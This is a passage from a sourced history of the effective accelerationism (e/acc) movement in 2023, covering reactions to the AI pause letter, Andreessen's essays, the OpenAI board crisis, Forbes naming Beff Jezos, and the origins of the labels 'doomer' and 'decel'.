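Less than a day after the pause letter officially became public, *TIME* published a much more drastic proposal, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (Yudkowsky, 2023). Yudkowsky wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected those who had signed. He had not signed because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for "too little to solve it".

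Yudkowsky wanted to stop large training runs everywhere and indefinitely, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He would shut down the large GPU clusters, cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient. Governments would track every GPU sold. If a country outside the international agreement built a cluster, he wrote, other countries should be willing to destroy the data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Readers argued about whether this was a call for violence. He proposed that states use military force to enforce the agreement, but he did not propose nuclear strikes or attacks by private individuals.

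Peter Doocy of Fox News soon cited the essay when he asked the White House press secretary about the existential risk from AI, according to Know Your Meme.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay in Time was in some ways an easier target for e/acc than the letter. The movement's founders had warned of GPU controls and world government, and critics could have accused them of exaggerating. Yudkowsky, the best-known AI pessimist, was now asking for GPU tracking and worldwide enforcement, including airstrikes on rogue data centers if necessary. The Future of Life Institute's letter included hardware tracking only as one item in a long list and did not mention airstrikes.

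### What e/acc's founders posted

The available evidence cannot settle whether accelerationists reacted more to the essay than to the letter. The sources consulted turned up no dated posts about either text by Beff Jezos, bayeslord, Andreessen or Masad from 28 March to the end of April, and no Twitter Space about the letter.

E/acc accounts probably did not all keep quiet about the letter. Jezos had recently refused to tone down his posts, and the letter was a far bigger provocation than anything he had been mocking. The gap in the record more likely reflects what other people thought worth noting. Know Your Meme lists several popular posts about the letter, including a Gary Marcus tweet with over 6,000 likes and a cartoon of Musk chasing ChatGPT with about 2,400, but none from an e/acc account. Zvi discusses well over a dozen opponents of the letter and names no e/acc figure in his own commentary,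 although he followed these arguments closely.

The guests on the podcast Moment of Zen are another small clue. The show had invited Jezos and bayeslord to debate AI safety on 11 March. On 31 March its host, Erik Torenberg, recorded a debate about the letter. The guests were Anton Troynikov of the startup Chroma and Flo Crivello of Lindy AI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *AI open letter debate, pausers + what scares us*. The episode's description doesn't label either of them e/acc. Torenberg knew Jezos and bayeslord and could presumably have asked them back, but their absence may mean only that they were busy or had just been on.

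Andreessen later published a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words in which he told people to stop "freaking out" about AI, as Guzman (2023) reported on 6 June in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*.

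## How did e/acc spread on X between April and December 2023?

E/acc's audience grew a good deal between April and December 2023, but nobody seems to have measured it before December. The only follower counts for Beff Jezos, its best-known voice, date from the first days of that month. The evidence for the earlier months is indirect: which well-known people put "e/acc" in their profiles, when newspapers covered the movement, and what Marc Andreessen wrote about AI. This evidence suggests that outsiders began to notice e/acc around July and that it became a news story in October.

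### Followers, tags and searches

On 1 December, Forbes identified the owner of @BasedBeffJezos as Guillaume Verdon and reported that the account had about 50,000 followers. Pirate Wires' *Thot Police* (2023), an attack on that article, gave the same figure the next day. Mike Solana, who wrote it, may have taken the number from Forbes, so this is probably one count rather than two. Santiago Cortés then put the figure at 67,100 in *E/acc rising*, an essay for the newsletter Dirt. The essay is undated, but it describes the Forbes article as brand new and links to news of job cuts that Spotify announced on 4 December, so it probably came out that week.

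By these figures, the account gained 17,100 followers, or about a third, in roughly a week, but the real gain was probably smaller. The 67,100 figure looks like a number someone read off the profile, because X shows large counts to the nearest hundred. The 50,000 figure looks rounded, and a reporter could have noted it some time before publication. If the account had 58,000 followers on 1 December, it gained 9,100, or about a sixth.

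Follower counts are also a poor measure of support. Journalists, critics and AI safety researchers had reasons to follow Jezos, and plenty of people who liked e/acc may have followed someone else. The lack of a spring count to compare with December's is a bigger problem, because without one nobody can tell how fast the account grew after the pause letter. Archived copies of the profile page might provide one.

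The profile tag would be a better measure of support, because people choose to add it, but nobody seems to have counted the accounts that carried it either. The best substitute is what observers remember. Daniel Bashir, a machine-learning engineer and an editor at the AI magazine The Gradient, told Santiago Cortés that he had noticed the tag on more and more profiles "a few months ago", which would mean late summer or early autumn. He thought e/acc had grown from a fairly small subculture into "one with a very loud voice", which describes how vocal its supporters were as much as how many there were. Santiago Cortés found the tag on many of the verified Silicon Valley accounts one would expect, but on even more ordinary users' accounts, and counted at least seven variants of it.

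Nobody seems to have published search figures showing when people outside those circles became curious about e/acc. The closest substitute is the view count for Know Your Meme's *What Is 'Effective Accelerationism,' The AI-Inspired Ideology*, a short guide for people who had seen the tag. It was published on 25 July 2023 and had 6,407 views in a copy saved around the end of 2025, which is a small number for more than two years. Grimes's March 2023 post about "aligned acceleration" had more than a hundred times as many, but the two counts aren't directly comparable because X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, while people must choose to open a guide. Most people who came across e/acc probably did so on X and didn't look much further.

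### Andreessen's June essay

When Andreessen spoke to e/acc's founders in March, he wasn't sure whether he counted as one of them. On 6 June he published "Why AI Will Save the World", a long essay defending AI. He didn't need e/acc to find readers, because he had co-created one of the first popular web browsers and his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in technology companies. Those investments also gave him a financial interest in the argument.

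SiliconANGLE (2023) summarised the essay on the day it came out. Andreessen described the fear of AI as one of many moral panics in which "a social contagion" convinces people that a new technology will destroy society. He considered scepticism healthy, but not hysteria. He divided the people demanding restrictions into "Baptists", who sincerely believe AI is dangerous, and "Bootleggers", who stand to gain from the rules. Economists take these terms from American Prohibition, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers profited from. He also likened the people most worried about extinction to a cult.

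Jezos had in effect called the largest AI companies Bootleggers when he spoke to Grimes in March. E/acc's founders had been making this argument to a few hundred or a few thousand listeners, and Andreessen's June essay brought it to the general business press. He may not have got it from them, since the Baptists and Bootleggers theory is decades old.

Marc Andreessen gave a political reason for writing "Why AI Will Save the World". Shin (2023) reported on 29 June that he had told the technology writer Ben Thompson that a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington. Two events in May, both more recent and more official than the pause letter, could have given him that impression. Sam Altman told a Senate hearing that OpenAI wanted to work with the government to prevent problems, and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a short statement about the "risk of extinction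 from AI". According to The New Atlantis, the signatories included leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and senior executives from Google and Microsoft.

The essay also spread through e/acc's own channels. Ten days after the essay, the firm posted a podcast, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, in which Andreessen and Casado (2023) argued that the free market should decide AI's future. Andreessen then defended the essay in a Twitter Space with Anton Troynikov, who had debated the pause letter on the podcast Moment of Zen in March, and finished by taking questions from a selected group of AI founders. Moment of Zen, whose regular listeners had already heard the e/acc founders on the show, republished the conversation as *Marc Andreessen and Anton Troynikov on Why AI Will Save the World*.

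### The tag on famous profiles

In its July guide, Know Your Meme said that "various tech-adjacent internet personalities" had taken up the label. Three days later, on 28 July, Business Insider published an article by Hasan Chowdhury that looks like the first on e/acc in a large general outlet. The headline called e/acc Silicon Valley's "favorite obscure theory" and said Andreessen had embraced it.

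On 7 September, The Irish Times' *Tech titans push for their utopia but at what cost* (2023) reported that e/acc had "begun popping up" in profiles on X and named Andreessen and Garry Tan among those who had added the tag. Tan runs Y Combinator, which gives start-ups money and training in return for a share of the company. Neither man seems to have announced the change, so the exact dates are unknown, but Tan had added the tag by 7 September and Andreessen had probably done so by late July.

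Tan's support may have mattered more inside the industry than Andreessen's. Founders who hope to get into Y Combinator have good reason to notice what its president puts next to his name, and it is easy to copy. This is a guess about their motives, though, and no one has shown that applicants copied him.

The New Atlantis also lists Notion co-founder Chris Prucha, Intercom co-founder Ciaran Lee, and Jim O'Neill, a science investor and former government official, among the people whose attention e/acc had caught. It says only some of the people on its list used the tag, without specifying which, and the article came out after Forbes had named Verdon, so these names can't help date e/acc's growth. More usefully, the magazine observes that many of the technologists who took to e/acc didn't work on AI. In its account, they were tired of a decade of hostility to the tech industry in general, and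 arguments about AI safety can't explain why they joined.

Altman jokingly replied "you cannot out-accelerate me" to one of Jezos's posts, Roose recalls in *The Automation Race*, a reprint of a 10 December New York Times column. The reply was good publicity for e/acc but hardly an endorsement, since Altman had signed the extinction statement in May.

Roose's change of mind is better evidence, because he had followed e/acc for a year. When he first heard of it, in about December 2022, it seemed to consist mainly of bored tech workers talking late at night, and he dismissed it as a "fringe novelty". He began to take it seriously after people like Andreessen turned up in the Twitter Spaces. Roose says Andreessen announced there that he too believed in effective accelerationism, which is firmer than what Andreessen said in the March transcript. Roose probably mixed up the Spaces with the later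 profile tag and essays. By December 2023 he was describing a movement with parties and programming events around San Francisco, some of whose leaders had moved on from AI to promoting cryptocurrency or nuclear fusion.

Press descriptions of e/acc also changed quickly. *Effective X*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes the statement that e/acc "took off in 2023" from a second Business Insider article, published at the end of the year.

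| Date in 2023 | Outlet | How it described e/acc |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July | Know Your Meme | A label used by "tech-adjacent internet personalities" |
| 28 July | Business Insider | Silicon Valley's "favorite obscure theory" |
| 7 September | The Irish Times | The "latest obscure philosophy" |
| 7 October | The Information | A movement "taking over Silicon Valley" |
| 1 December | Forbes | A movement "sweeping Silicon Valley" |
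| 10 December | The New York Times | "gaining steam in Silicon Valley" |
| 30 December | Business Insider | A movement that "took off in 2023" |

An Irish Times column called e/acc "obscure", and exactly a month later The Information said it was "taking over Silicon Valley". It can't have grown that much in a month. The Information is a subscription publication for people in the technology business, and an editor there has a better story if a movement is taking over than if a few hundred people have changed their display names. The descriptions reflect journalists' interest, and by October they probably overstated the movement's size.

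Much of this coverage was unfriendly. The Irish Times advised its readers to be wary of an industry with a poor record of foreseeing the consequences of its inventions, and The Information's headline began "It's a Cult". Even hostile articles introduced readers to the name, and e/acc's supporters enjoyed being attacked. Roose reports that when officials in Washington started to warn about e/acc, its supporters took this as proof that they had "trolled the right people".

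### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

On 16 October Andreessen published a second, angrier essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). It begins with "We are being lied to" and then consists largely of short statements that start with "We believe". In his view, the lie is that technology takes jobs, widens inequality and threatens the future. He argues that growth can come only from a larger population, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, he concludes that technology is the only lasting source of growth and that anything that slows it makes everyone poorer in the long run.

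Parts of Andreessen's manifesto resemble e/acc's founding posts. He takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Nick Land, and swarthy had already written of "technocapital" in May 2022. He wants to raise everybody's energy use to the level of rich countries and then multiply it by a thousand. He says he believes in accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". At the end he lists more than fifty "patron saints", including Friedrich Nietzsche, Land and the fictional industrialist John Galt. Roose points out that the list also includes Based Beff Jezos and bayeslord, two pseudonymous Twitter users.

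E/acc's founders were much less attached to human beings than Andreessen, who insists that the machine "is not anti-human", that it works for us, and that people will always be the masters of technology. The founders' early writing looked forward to new forms of consciousness, and Roose quotes a passage about creating "unthinkable next-generation lifeforms". Readers who came to e/acc through the manifesto would have met a more conventional version, which was easier for an executive to put in a profile. In that version, AI cures diseases, goods become cheap and the human population grows to 50 billion or more.

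Only one of the manifesto's fifteen sections is about AI, but it contains the manifesto's most notorious claim. Andreessen writes that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". By this reasoning, if a delay pushes an AI-discovered cure from 2030 to 2031, the people who caused the delay are to blame for everyone who dies in between. In *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine, and objected that AI might also kill people. Both objections are fair. The pause letter, for example, would have left existing medical tools alone. Andreessen could answer that future cures might depend on more powerful general models. But then the argument depends on how likely those models are to save people and how likely they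 are to kill them, and accusing opponents of murder doesn't help estimate either probability.

The manifesto also lists its enemies, which Andreessen says are bad ideas, not bad people. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* quotes his central claim that society has suffered a "mass demoralization campaign for six decades" under names such as "sustainability", "social responsibility", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". "Existential risk" is the first of the twelve phrases he lists, but most of the others come from environmentalism and corporate management, and six decades reach back to the 1960s, long before AI safety existed as a field. Grosser's *Techno Optimist Manifesto Andreessen redacted by Grosser*, an artwork that blanks out most of the text, leaves visible a separate line saying that the enemy is "deceleration, de-growth,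 depopulation". Andreessen had thus taken e/acc's complaint about people who want to slow things down and applied it to much more than AI.

404 Media's headline slightly overstates what he wrote, since the passage about murder concerns "deceleration" and doesn't mention regulation. Readers who think most regulation slows AI will see no difference between the two.

Reviewers mostly noticed the manifesto's hostility. Meyer called it an "effective-accelerationist manifesto" and observed that it and the June essay both had cheerful titles but mostly attacked opponents. He liked its vision of abundance but complained that Andreessen had condemned everyone between himself and the most extreme pessimists. The statistician Nate Silver agreed with 84 per cent of the roughly 108 claims he reviewed, but he objected to accelerating AI in the face of existential risk. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the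 cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in November with his own alternative, d/acc.

The most widely read reply came from Ezra Klein in The New York Times. According to Mother Jones, Klein used his first column after three months of book leave to rebut the manifesto. He wrote that "reactionary futurism is accelerationist in affect but decelerationist in practice", because contempt for most of society would turn people against growth. Mother Jones says e/acc began with a few anonymous accounts in 2022 and has "since taken off, culminating" in the manifesto.

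The manifesto was only partly the movement's own achievement. Andreessen had been publishing essays in praise of technology since 2011, and he would probably have written something similar in 2023 even if Jezos had never opened an account. He gave e/acc a text that journalists could quote, by an author their readers knew. For example, *Effective obfuscation*, by the technology critic Molly White in Citation Needed, quotes Andreessen's words about murder and then moves straight to what effective accelerationists believe.

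### The OpenAI board crisis

On 6 November, a few hours after OpenAI's first developer conference, hundreds of people danced at an e/acc party a few blocks away in San Francisco. Eleven days later, OpenAI's board fired Altman.

Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for everyone's benefit. When it later needed investors, it set up a company with capped profits and left the nonprofit's board in control. The board therefore had the power to remove Altman as chief executive, and on Friday 17 November four of its six directors voted to do so: OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the policy researcher Helen Toner and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. They also removed Greg Brockman, another co-founder, as chairman, and he resigned. They said publicly only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Almost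 all the staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. By the following Wednesday Altman was set to return, and of the four directors who had voted to remove him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

Within a day, e/acc accounts were blaming effective altruists and "doomers" for Altman's firing. Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, collected some of their posts from that weekend. Andreessen wrote "E/acc!" on Saturday afternoon. He also reposted a thread in which Matt Parlmer, the founder of a manufacturing company, told "Doomer people" that they had wasted their one shot on a "ridiculous stunt". "This was always their plan," Jezos wrote. "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." He predicted that no one would trust effective altruists or doomers again, and advised his followers to make sure their own boards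 were "e/acc-friendly".

The investor David Sacks, who according to Lichtenberg spoke for much of Silicon Valley, wanted Altman back and the board replaced by founders and investors. He also thought the nonprofit should become an ordinary company. Someone could want all this without caring about e/acc, because a board that can dismiss a popular chief executive without warning is bad for investors. But the word "doomer" was already in use as a label for the kind of people held responsible, and the complaint about the board merged easily with e/acc's complaint about doomers.

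When these posts appeared, nobody outside OpenAI knew why the board had acted. Lichtenberg noted this, adding that several news reports pointed to worries about safety, but he too told the story as accelerationists against doomers. Other writers kept this frame after Altman's return. Julia Steinberg's *Move Fast and Make Things*, published in The Free Press on 19 December, called the dispute partly a fight over "the soul of Silicon Valley" between effective altruists and e/acc. Steinberg acknowledged that Altman does not call himself e/acc, but thought his push to sell products and grow quickly had made him the movement's "poster boy". Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, by the philosopher Émile Torres, was more careful, describing the ideological battle as something "some believe" and as the media's framing.

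There was some basis for the claim that OpenAI's board had a "doomer" faction. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, a large funder associated with effective altruism, and McCauley sat on the board of a leading effective altruist charity. Sutskever co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people.

Later accounts mostly attribute Altman's dismissal to the board's distrust of him rather than a dispute over safety. Emmett Shear, who served as interim chief executive for a few days, wrote on X on 20 November that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety, security or the pace of development. A sceptic might discount this finding because OpenAI's new board commissioned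 the investigation and released only the summary. But in a podcast interview that May, Toner, who had no reason to protect Altman, said that he had repeatedly withheld information from the directors and that they had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever confirmed that he had written the directors a long memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying.

Toner also said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures, which directors who worry about AI risk would probably mind more than others. But these accounts describe a board that thought it could not believe its chief executive. None describes a plan to infiltrate the company or an attempt to stop it from building something. Jezos's version at best greatly exaggerates the role of safety concerns.

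The fight at OpenAI still helped e/acc a great deal. It was among the biggest business stories of the year, and it introduced e/acc to new readers as one side of an ideological war over AI, even though the movement had no one in the boardroom. Nobody recorded how many followers Jezos gained that week, so the effect on his audience can only be inferred.

### Forbes names Verdon

On Friday 1 December, Emily Baker-White of Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon. Forbes had sent recordings to the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver, whose analysis supported a match between the two voices. Verdon then gave Forbes an interview in which, according to Santiago Cortés, he described himself as "just a gentle Canadian" and said that the intensity of his online persona was "what gets algorithmically amplified".

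Forbes argued that revealing Jezos's identity was in the public interest. It presented him as the leader of a movement sweeping Silicon Valley, with extreme ideas and powerful admirers.

Solana replied the next day in the Pirate Wires piece. He accused Forbes of "doxing" Verdon, by which he meant publishing a man's legal name against his wishes, and said that Verdon had granted the interview under extreme emotional distress. He also thought the article hinted at some closeness to white supremacy, which he called wild. He had seen some of Baker-White's emails and reported that she had settled the question of public interest in discussion with her editors. He concluded that exposing anonymous people was the policy of Forbes's whole technology team. His main argument was that Verdon, with an early-stage start-up and 50,000 followers, was far too minor to deserve this. He believed the real targets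 were Andreessen and Tan.

Just after midnight, London time, on 3 December, an X user made a similar complaint in a note written to correct another user's post (Birdwatch Archive, 2023). The user accused Forbes of doxing and called the practice broadly unethical and in some cases criminal. Anyone enrolled in X's note-writing scheme can write such a note, and X displays it publicly only if enough raters who usually disagree find it helpful. This note is therefore evidence only of one user's anger.

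Solana's argument about proportion is weaker than it looks, because six weeks earlier one of the best-known investors in the world had declared Jezos a patron saint, and the head of Y Combinator used his movement's label. Verdon was also campaigning against AI regulation while running a company that hoped to sell AI hardware, and his readers couldn't know that. Forbes could have reported the conflict of interest without naming him, but perhaps not very convincingly. The founders had first used pseudonyms so that their employers' PR departments wouldn't censor them, which mattered much less once Verdon worked for himself. That won't persuade people who value anonymity for its own sake, including Solana, who wanted to discuss whether anyone should be able to revoke another person's anonymity at all.

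The article did not hurt e/acc. Verdon posted a photograph of himself under his real name the next day. Dirt's count of 67,100 followers probably dates from the same week, and the account appears to have been growing, even on a cautious reading of the figures. Roose thought the unmasking took away some of e/acc's mystique but did not make its followers less enthusiastic.

The Forbes article may not explain all of that week's growth. On the Saturday, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, spoke at a defence conference and warned against the "move fast and break things" attitude of what she called "effective acceleration". "You can't break things when you are talking about AI," she said. Anyone who looked up the phrase that weekend would have found the Forbes article and the row about it, so the effects of the speech and the article cannot be separated.

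Verdon declined to talk to Roose because he had had enough of the press that week, but he did talk to podcasters. The hosts of one podcast asked him how the reporters had found him, how he had built the anonymous account, and what was next for e/acc, according to *Who is Beff Jezos*, the episode's listing on the audiobook service Mofibo. On 29 December he appeared under his own name on Lex Fridman's podcast, where Fridman introduced him as the creator of the movement.

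In March, Verdon had told Grimes that he and his friends were only some anonymous people on Twitter, but by the end of the year a national business magazine was covering his interview with Fridman. Mollman (2023), in *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space*, built an article for Fortune around Verdon's remark that he is "for billionaires", and reported his opinion of Jeff Bezos. Verdon compared billionaires' influence to "proof-of-stake voting", a method some cryptocurrencies use that gives more say to people who hold more of the currency. He thought that billionaires can plan over decades or centuries, while politicians win elections by speaking well on television.

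## Where did "doomer" and "decel" come from, and how did they spread?

By late 2023, journalists often explained e/acc by naming the people it was against. Citation Needed wrote that e/acc's supporters dismiss anyone who warns of risks as a "doomer" or a "decel". People often use the two words as synonyms, but they have different histories. "Doomer" was in use more than a decade before e/acc existed, mostly in discussions about oil. "Decel" is much newer and seems to have started as e/acc slang.

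### Oil, and then a cartoon

In the 2000s, "doomer" usually meant someone who thought that oil was about to run short and that civilisation would not survive the shortage. Wiktionary still lists this meaning, defining a doomer as a person who believes that oil depletion will inevitably cause a severe recession or depression, followed by a "Malthusian catastrophe", in which a population outgrows its resources and collapses. The entry quotes the environmental writer David Holmgren, who complained in 2009 that people who warned of famine and war were called Malthusians "or just 'doomer'".

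Hemenway (2010), in *The Origins of Peak Oil Doomerism*, wrote that many people worried about oil "chafe at the label of doomer", though he admitted that many of them, including himself, had an apocalyptic bent. (The essay has a 2006 copyright notice, so it may be four years older than its posting date.) Others accepted the name. Paul Chefurka, a Canadian who called himself a doomer, ran a website that encouraged readers to adapt their homes for a breakdown and reconsider having children.

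The doomers had their own insult, "cornucopian", for someone who believes that resources will never run out. When Hemenway suggested that the end of cheap oil might bring unemployment and hardship rather than collapse, hundreds of readers wrote to call him naive and a cornucopian. He first guessed that optimists and pessimists picked the future that suited their temperament, but later decided that Western culture teaches people to expect an apocalypse whenever times are uncertain. He added that the doomers might still be right, since explaining why someone expects a disaster doesn't show that it won't happen, and the same is true of predictions about AI.

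On 16 September 2018, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan turned the word "doomer" into a cartoon character. Know Your Meme's *Doomer* (2018) describes the character as a variation on Wojak, a crudely drawn man whom people adapt to show different moods. The Doomer was 23, drank too much, had no career prospects and hadn't made a friend since 2012. He was a counterpart to an earlier joke, the "30 Year-Old Boomer". By the next day, users had copied him to three more 4chan boards, where many used him to talk about their own depression.

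One version of the character still despaired over climate change and peak oil, in keeping with the older meaning, but most doomers were now miserable about their own lives. The original caption said that he "Cares... but knows there's nothing he can do". That poorly describes the people later called doomers for supporting a pause, since people who sign a petition usually think something can be done.

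### How the word reached AI

It is unclear exactly when people began calling AI pessimists doomers, but Beff Jezos was doing it by 3 March 2023. His use is still close to the cartoon, since his doomer is an unhappy person whom e/acc might rescue. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* he describes readers depressed by LessWrong as "completely doomerpilled". (To be "pilled" is to be converted to a belief, as in the film *The Matrix*.) He also says that mathematicians and physicists can fall into a "doomer rabbit hole" and become nihilists, and that he had climbed out of nihilism himself.

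AI researchers already talked about "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI will end in catastrophe, which made "doomer" an easy insult to apply. When the style magazine Dazed explained "AI doomers" to its readers in late 2023, it described p(doom) as perhaps the most important piece of jargon. Some people called doomers also used the word for themselves, usually with some irony.

Most journalists used "doomer" to mean someone who fears catastrophe, without the word's earlier association with depression. On 19 November 2023 Fortune contrasted accelerationists with "doomers", who worry that AI poses an existential risk. Prospect wrote in early 2024 that people who believe AI "could lead to the destruction of humanity" are known as doomers. Santiago Cortés, in contrast, described doomers as people who think that AI *will* bring humanity to a tragic end.

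Who counts as a doomer depends on whether the definition says "could" or "will". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent is a doomer by Prospect's definition and an optimist by Santiago Cortés's. A February 2024 copy of Wikipedia's *Doomer* gave a third definition, describing doomers as "extremely pessimistic or fatalistic" about problems such as overpopulation, peak oil and climate change, with runaway AI listed last. A campaigner who thinks regulation would solve the problem isn't fatalistic. In an argument, a speaker can label someone a doomer using the loosest definition, then attribute to them the beliefs described in the strictest one.

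### "Decel" and its ending

"Decel" is short for "decelerationist" or sometimes for "deceleration", and Wordtoolset's *Decel* gives both. E/acc's founders wrote about "proponents of deceleration" in July 2022. The short form was in use by the following March, when Jezos said "we call it 'decel psyop'" in the conversation with Andreessen. His wording implies that his friends had been saying it for some time. Amjad Masad used "decels" in the same conversation without explaining it.

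A CNBC primer republished by NBC Chicago says that a debate "known within tech circles as e/acc vs. decels" had been going on since 2021. Even if the debate is that old, the name can't be, because the earliest e/acc post Know Your Meme could find is from 31 May 2022. Perhaps CNBC was counting the founders' late-night conversations before they settled on a name.

In March 2023 the founders and their guests still used the two words differently, "doomer" for someone who was frightened and "decel" for someone who wanted power. Jezos said that decels "want top down control". Masad thought they were typically rich people who lived apart from the rest of society, and in the same remark he complained about international bodies that keep poor countries from using basic technology. So "decel" already covered much more than AI safety advocates nearly four weeks before the letter became public.

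The word also sounds like "incel", short for "involuntarily celibate". A Canadian student known as Alana started a website for such people in 1997. She shortened the phrase to "invcel", then dropped the "v" when a reader said "incel" would be easier to say. "Incel" later became the name of a bitter subculture of young men, and internet users turned "-cel" into a general suffix for labeling people they considered pathetic.

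It is hard to tell from "decel" alone whether anyone intended the echo of "incel", because the word could simply be short for "decelerationist". Related words are better evidence. Jezos talked about "doomercel people" in March, and in December Santiago Cortés listed "safetycels", people who think safety should come first. Neither word is a shortened form of a longer one, so at least some speakers had noticed the resemblance and enjoyed it.

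### The letter as an illustration

The economics blogger Noah Smith introduced "decel" to a wider readership in early October 2023. His Noahpinion post *Don't be a decel* calls it "a derogatory slang word used by the e/acc community" and then adopts it enthusiastically. Smith wrote the post the week two inventors of mRNA vaccines won the Nobel Prize, and his main examples of decels were opponents of vaccines and of solar power. He thought the anti-nuclear campaigners of the 1970s were perhaps the most successful decels of modern times.

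On AI, Smith said that most people were afraid for their jobs, and he attributed the fear of extinction to "a few online 'rationalists'". He didn't mention the pause letter. One reader replied that many computer scientists and engineers shared that fear, and linked to the extinction statement from May. The reader agreed with Smith about most technology, "but AI is different". "Decel" in Smith's sense doesn't really describe someone who is keen on vaccines and solar panels but wary of one kind of software.

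On 20 November 2023, while OpenAI was still in turmoil, the technology news site TechCrunch published a short glossary that explained "decels" by pointing to the people in technology, including Elon Musk, who had signed the open letter proposing a pause. It added that decels still want to build new AI and "just want to be more careful about it".

Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024) reprinted that passage on 29 July 2024 to illustrate its own definition of "decel". It defines a decel as someone who thinks AI and other new technologies are advancing "so quickly that they are likely to cause very serious problems" and who wants people to slow them down on purpose. The same post defines e/acc as a movement that believes such technologies should develop as quickly as possible "without any restrictions". The post appeared on the dictionary's blog about new words, which suggests that editors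 had noticed "decel" but does not mean they had decided to add it to the dictionary.

Cambridge's definition of "decel" is much milder than the insult. It attributes a belief about risk to decels without mentioning any wish to control people, and it doesn't label the word as rude. But it is too broad for many of the letter's signatories, who wanted to delay one kind of AI training and not necessarily to slow down "other new technologies".

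The letter clearly made "decel" easier to explain. Jezos's "hall monitors" had been a vague crowd, whereas the letter had named signatories asking for a slowdown. But TechCrunch used the letter as its example almost eight months later, and other outlets used different ones. City AM's *Inside the techno-optimist cult influencing OpenAI’s Sam Altman* defined "decels" as people in favour of regulating AI and cited President Biden as an example. Biden hadn't signed the letter, so the term would have been applied to people even without it.

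### What the words do in an argument

Together, the 2023 definitions of "decel" and "safetycel" cover nearly everyone who wants a six-month pause in training the largest models, a government regulator for AI, more research into controlling AI, or a smaller economy. These are different positions, and people who hold one often reject another. TechCrunch described decels as people who want a pause, while City AM described them as people who want regulation. Santiago Cortés included "de-growthers" among decels and used "safetycels" for people who want safety to come first.

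Jezos had a theory about why such people belong together. In the March conversation he appealed to the best-known theorem of the geneticist Ronald Fisher. Roughly, the more the members of a population differ in inherited fitness, the faster natural selection can raise the average. Jezos applied this to companies, cultures and products. He argued that to improve quickly, a society has to let people try many different things and accept that some will go badly. In his view, anyone who wants to control a society needs it to be predictable, so they suppress variation, which slows progress. He concluded that deceleration and the pursuit of control "are the same goal".

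The last step doesn't follow, because even if control always slows things down, people can want to slow something down for other reasons. Jezos conceded that more variation means "more potential for downside". If one possible downside is that everybody dies, people who don't wish to rule anyone still have a good reason to want less variation, because selection works only when some of the population survives its mistakes. In this argument, Jezos doesn't address whether AI could kill everybody, which is the question in dispute.

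Once listeners accept the theory, though, they treat calls for caution as evidence of a hunger for power. Critics then have to spend time proving they aren't against progress. When 404 Media reviewed Andreessen's manifesto in October 2023, its writer expected to be called a "decel" whatever they wrote, and made a point of saying they were "a big fan of 'technology' as an abstract concept".

Different people have put Musk in every camp. On 3 March 2023 Jezos saw him as an ally, saying that Musk wanted to "accelerate to the stars" and had probably bought Twitter because a "doomerpilled" culture would never get there. Later that month Musk signed the pause letter, and in July he announced xAI, a competitor to OpenAI. In November TechCrunch cited him as an example of a decel, and Fortune said that he "surprisingly" led the doomers. After Trump's return to office, Techmeme summarized a 404 Media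 article under the title *In backing Trump, effective accelerationists like Musk and Andreessen got a "Decel-in-Chief"*, which listed Musk as an accelerationist.

Musk's position in 2023 can be described without either word. He signed a letter asking for a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, but he also started a company to build AI. He was making rockets and electric cars too, so he didn't want less technology or growth in general. Some people suspected that he wanted the pause so that he could catch up. "Decel" fits his support for the pause, but it wrongly implies that he wanted to stop building AI or slow technology and growth in general, and it doesn't show whether the suspicion about his motive was right. Anyone trying to change his mind would need to know which of these points they were disputing.

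### Is there a real division?

The labels have some basis. According to The New Atlantis, people who worry about AI safety tend to follow the precautionary principle and avoid risks before acting, while effective accelerationists argue that "we will only learn by doing". A debate between these opposing approaches needs short names for the two sides. Smith's essay offers another defence. He accepts that most decels wouldn't describe themselves that way, but thinks their attitudes "end up working in that direction". On this view, the label describes effects rather than motives, so it can apply to people who obstruct a technology without meaning to.

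That defence works only if the speaker shows what the effects are. Smith gave evidence that vaccines saved lives and that a campaign had turned many Americans against them, but he gave no comparable evidence about AI.

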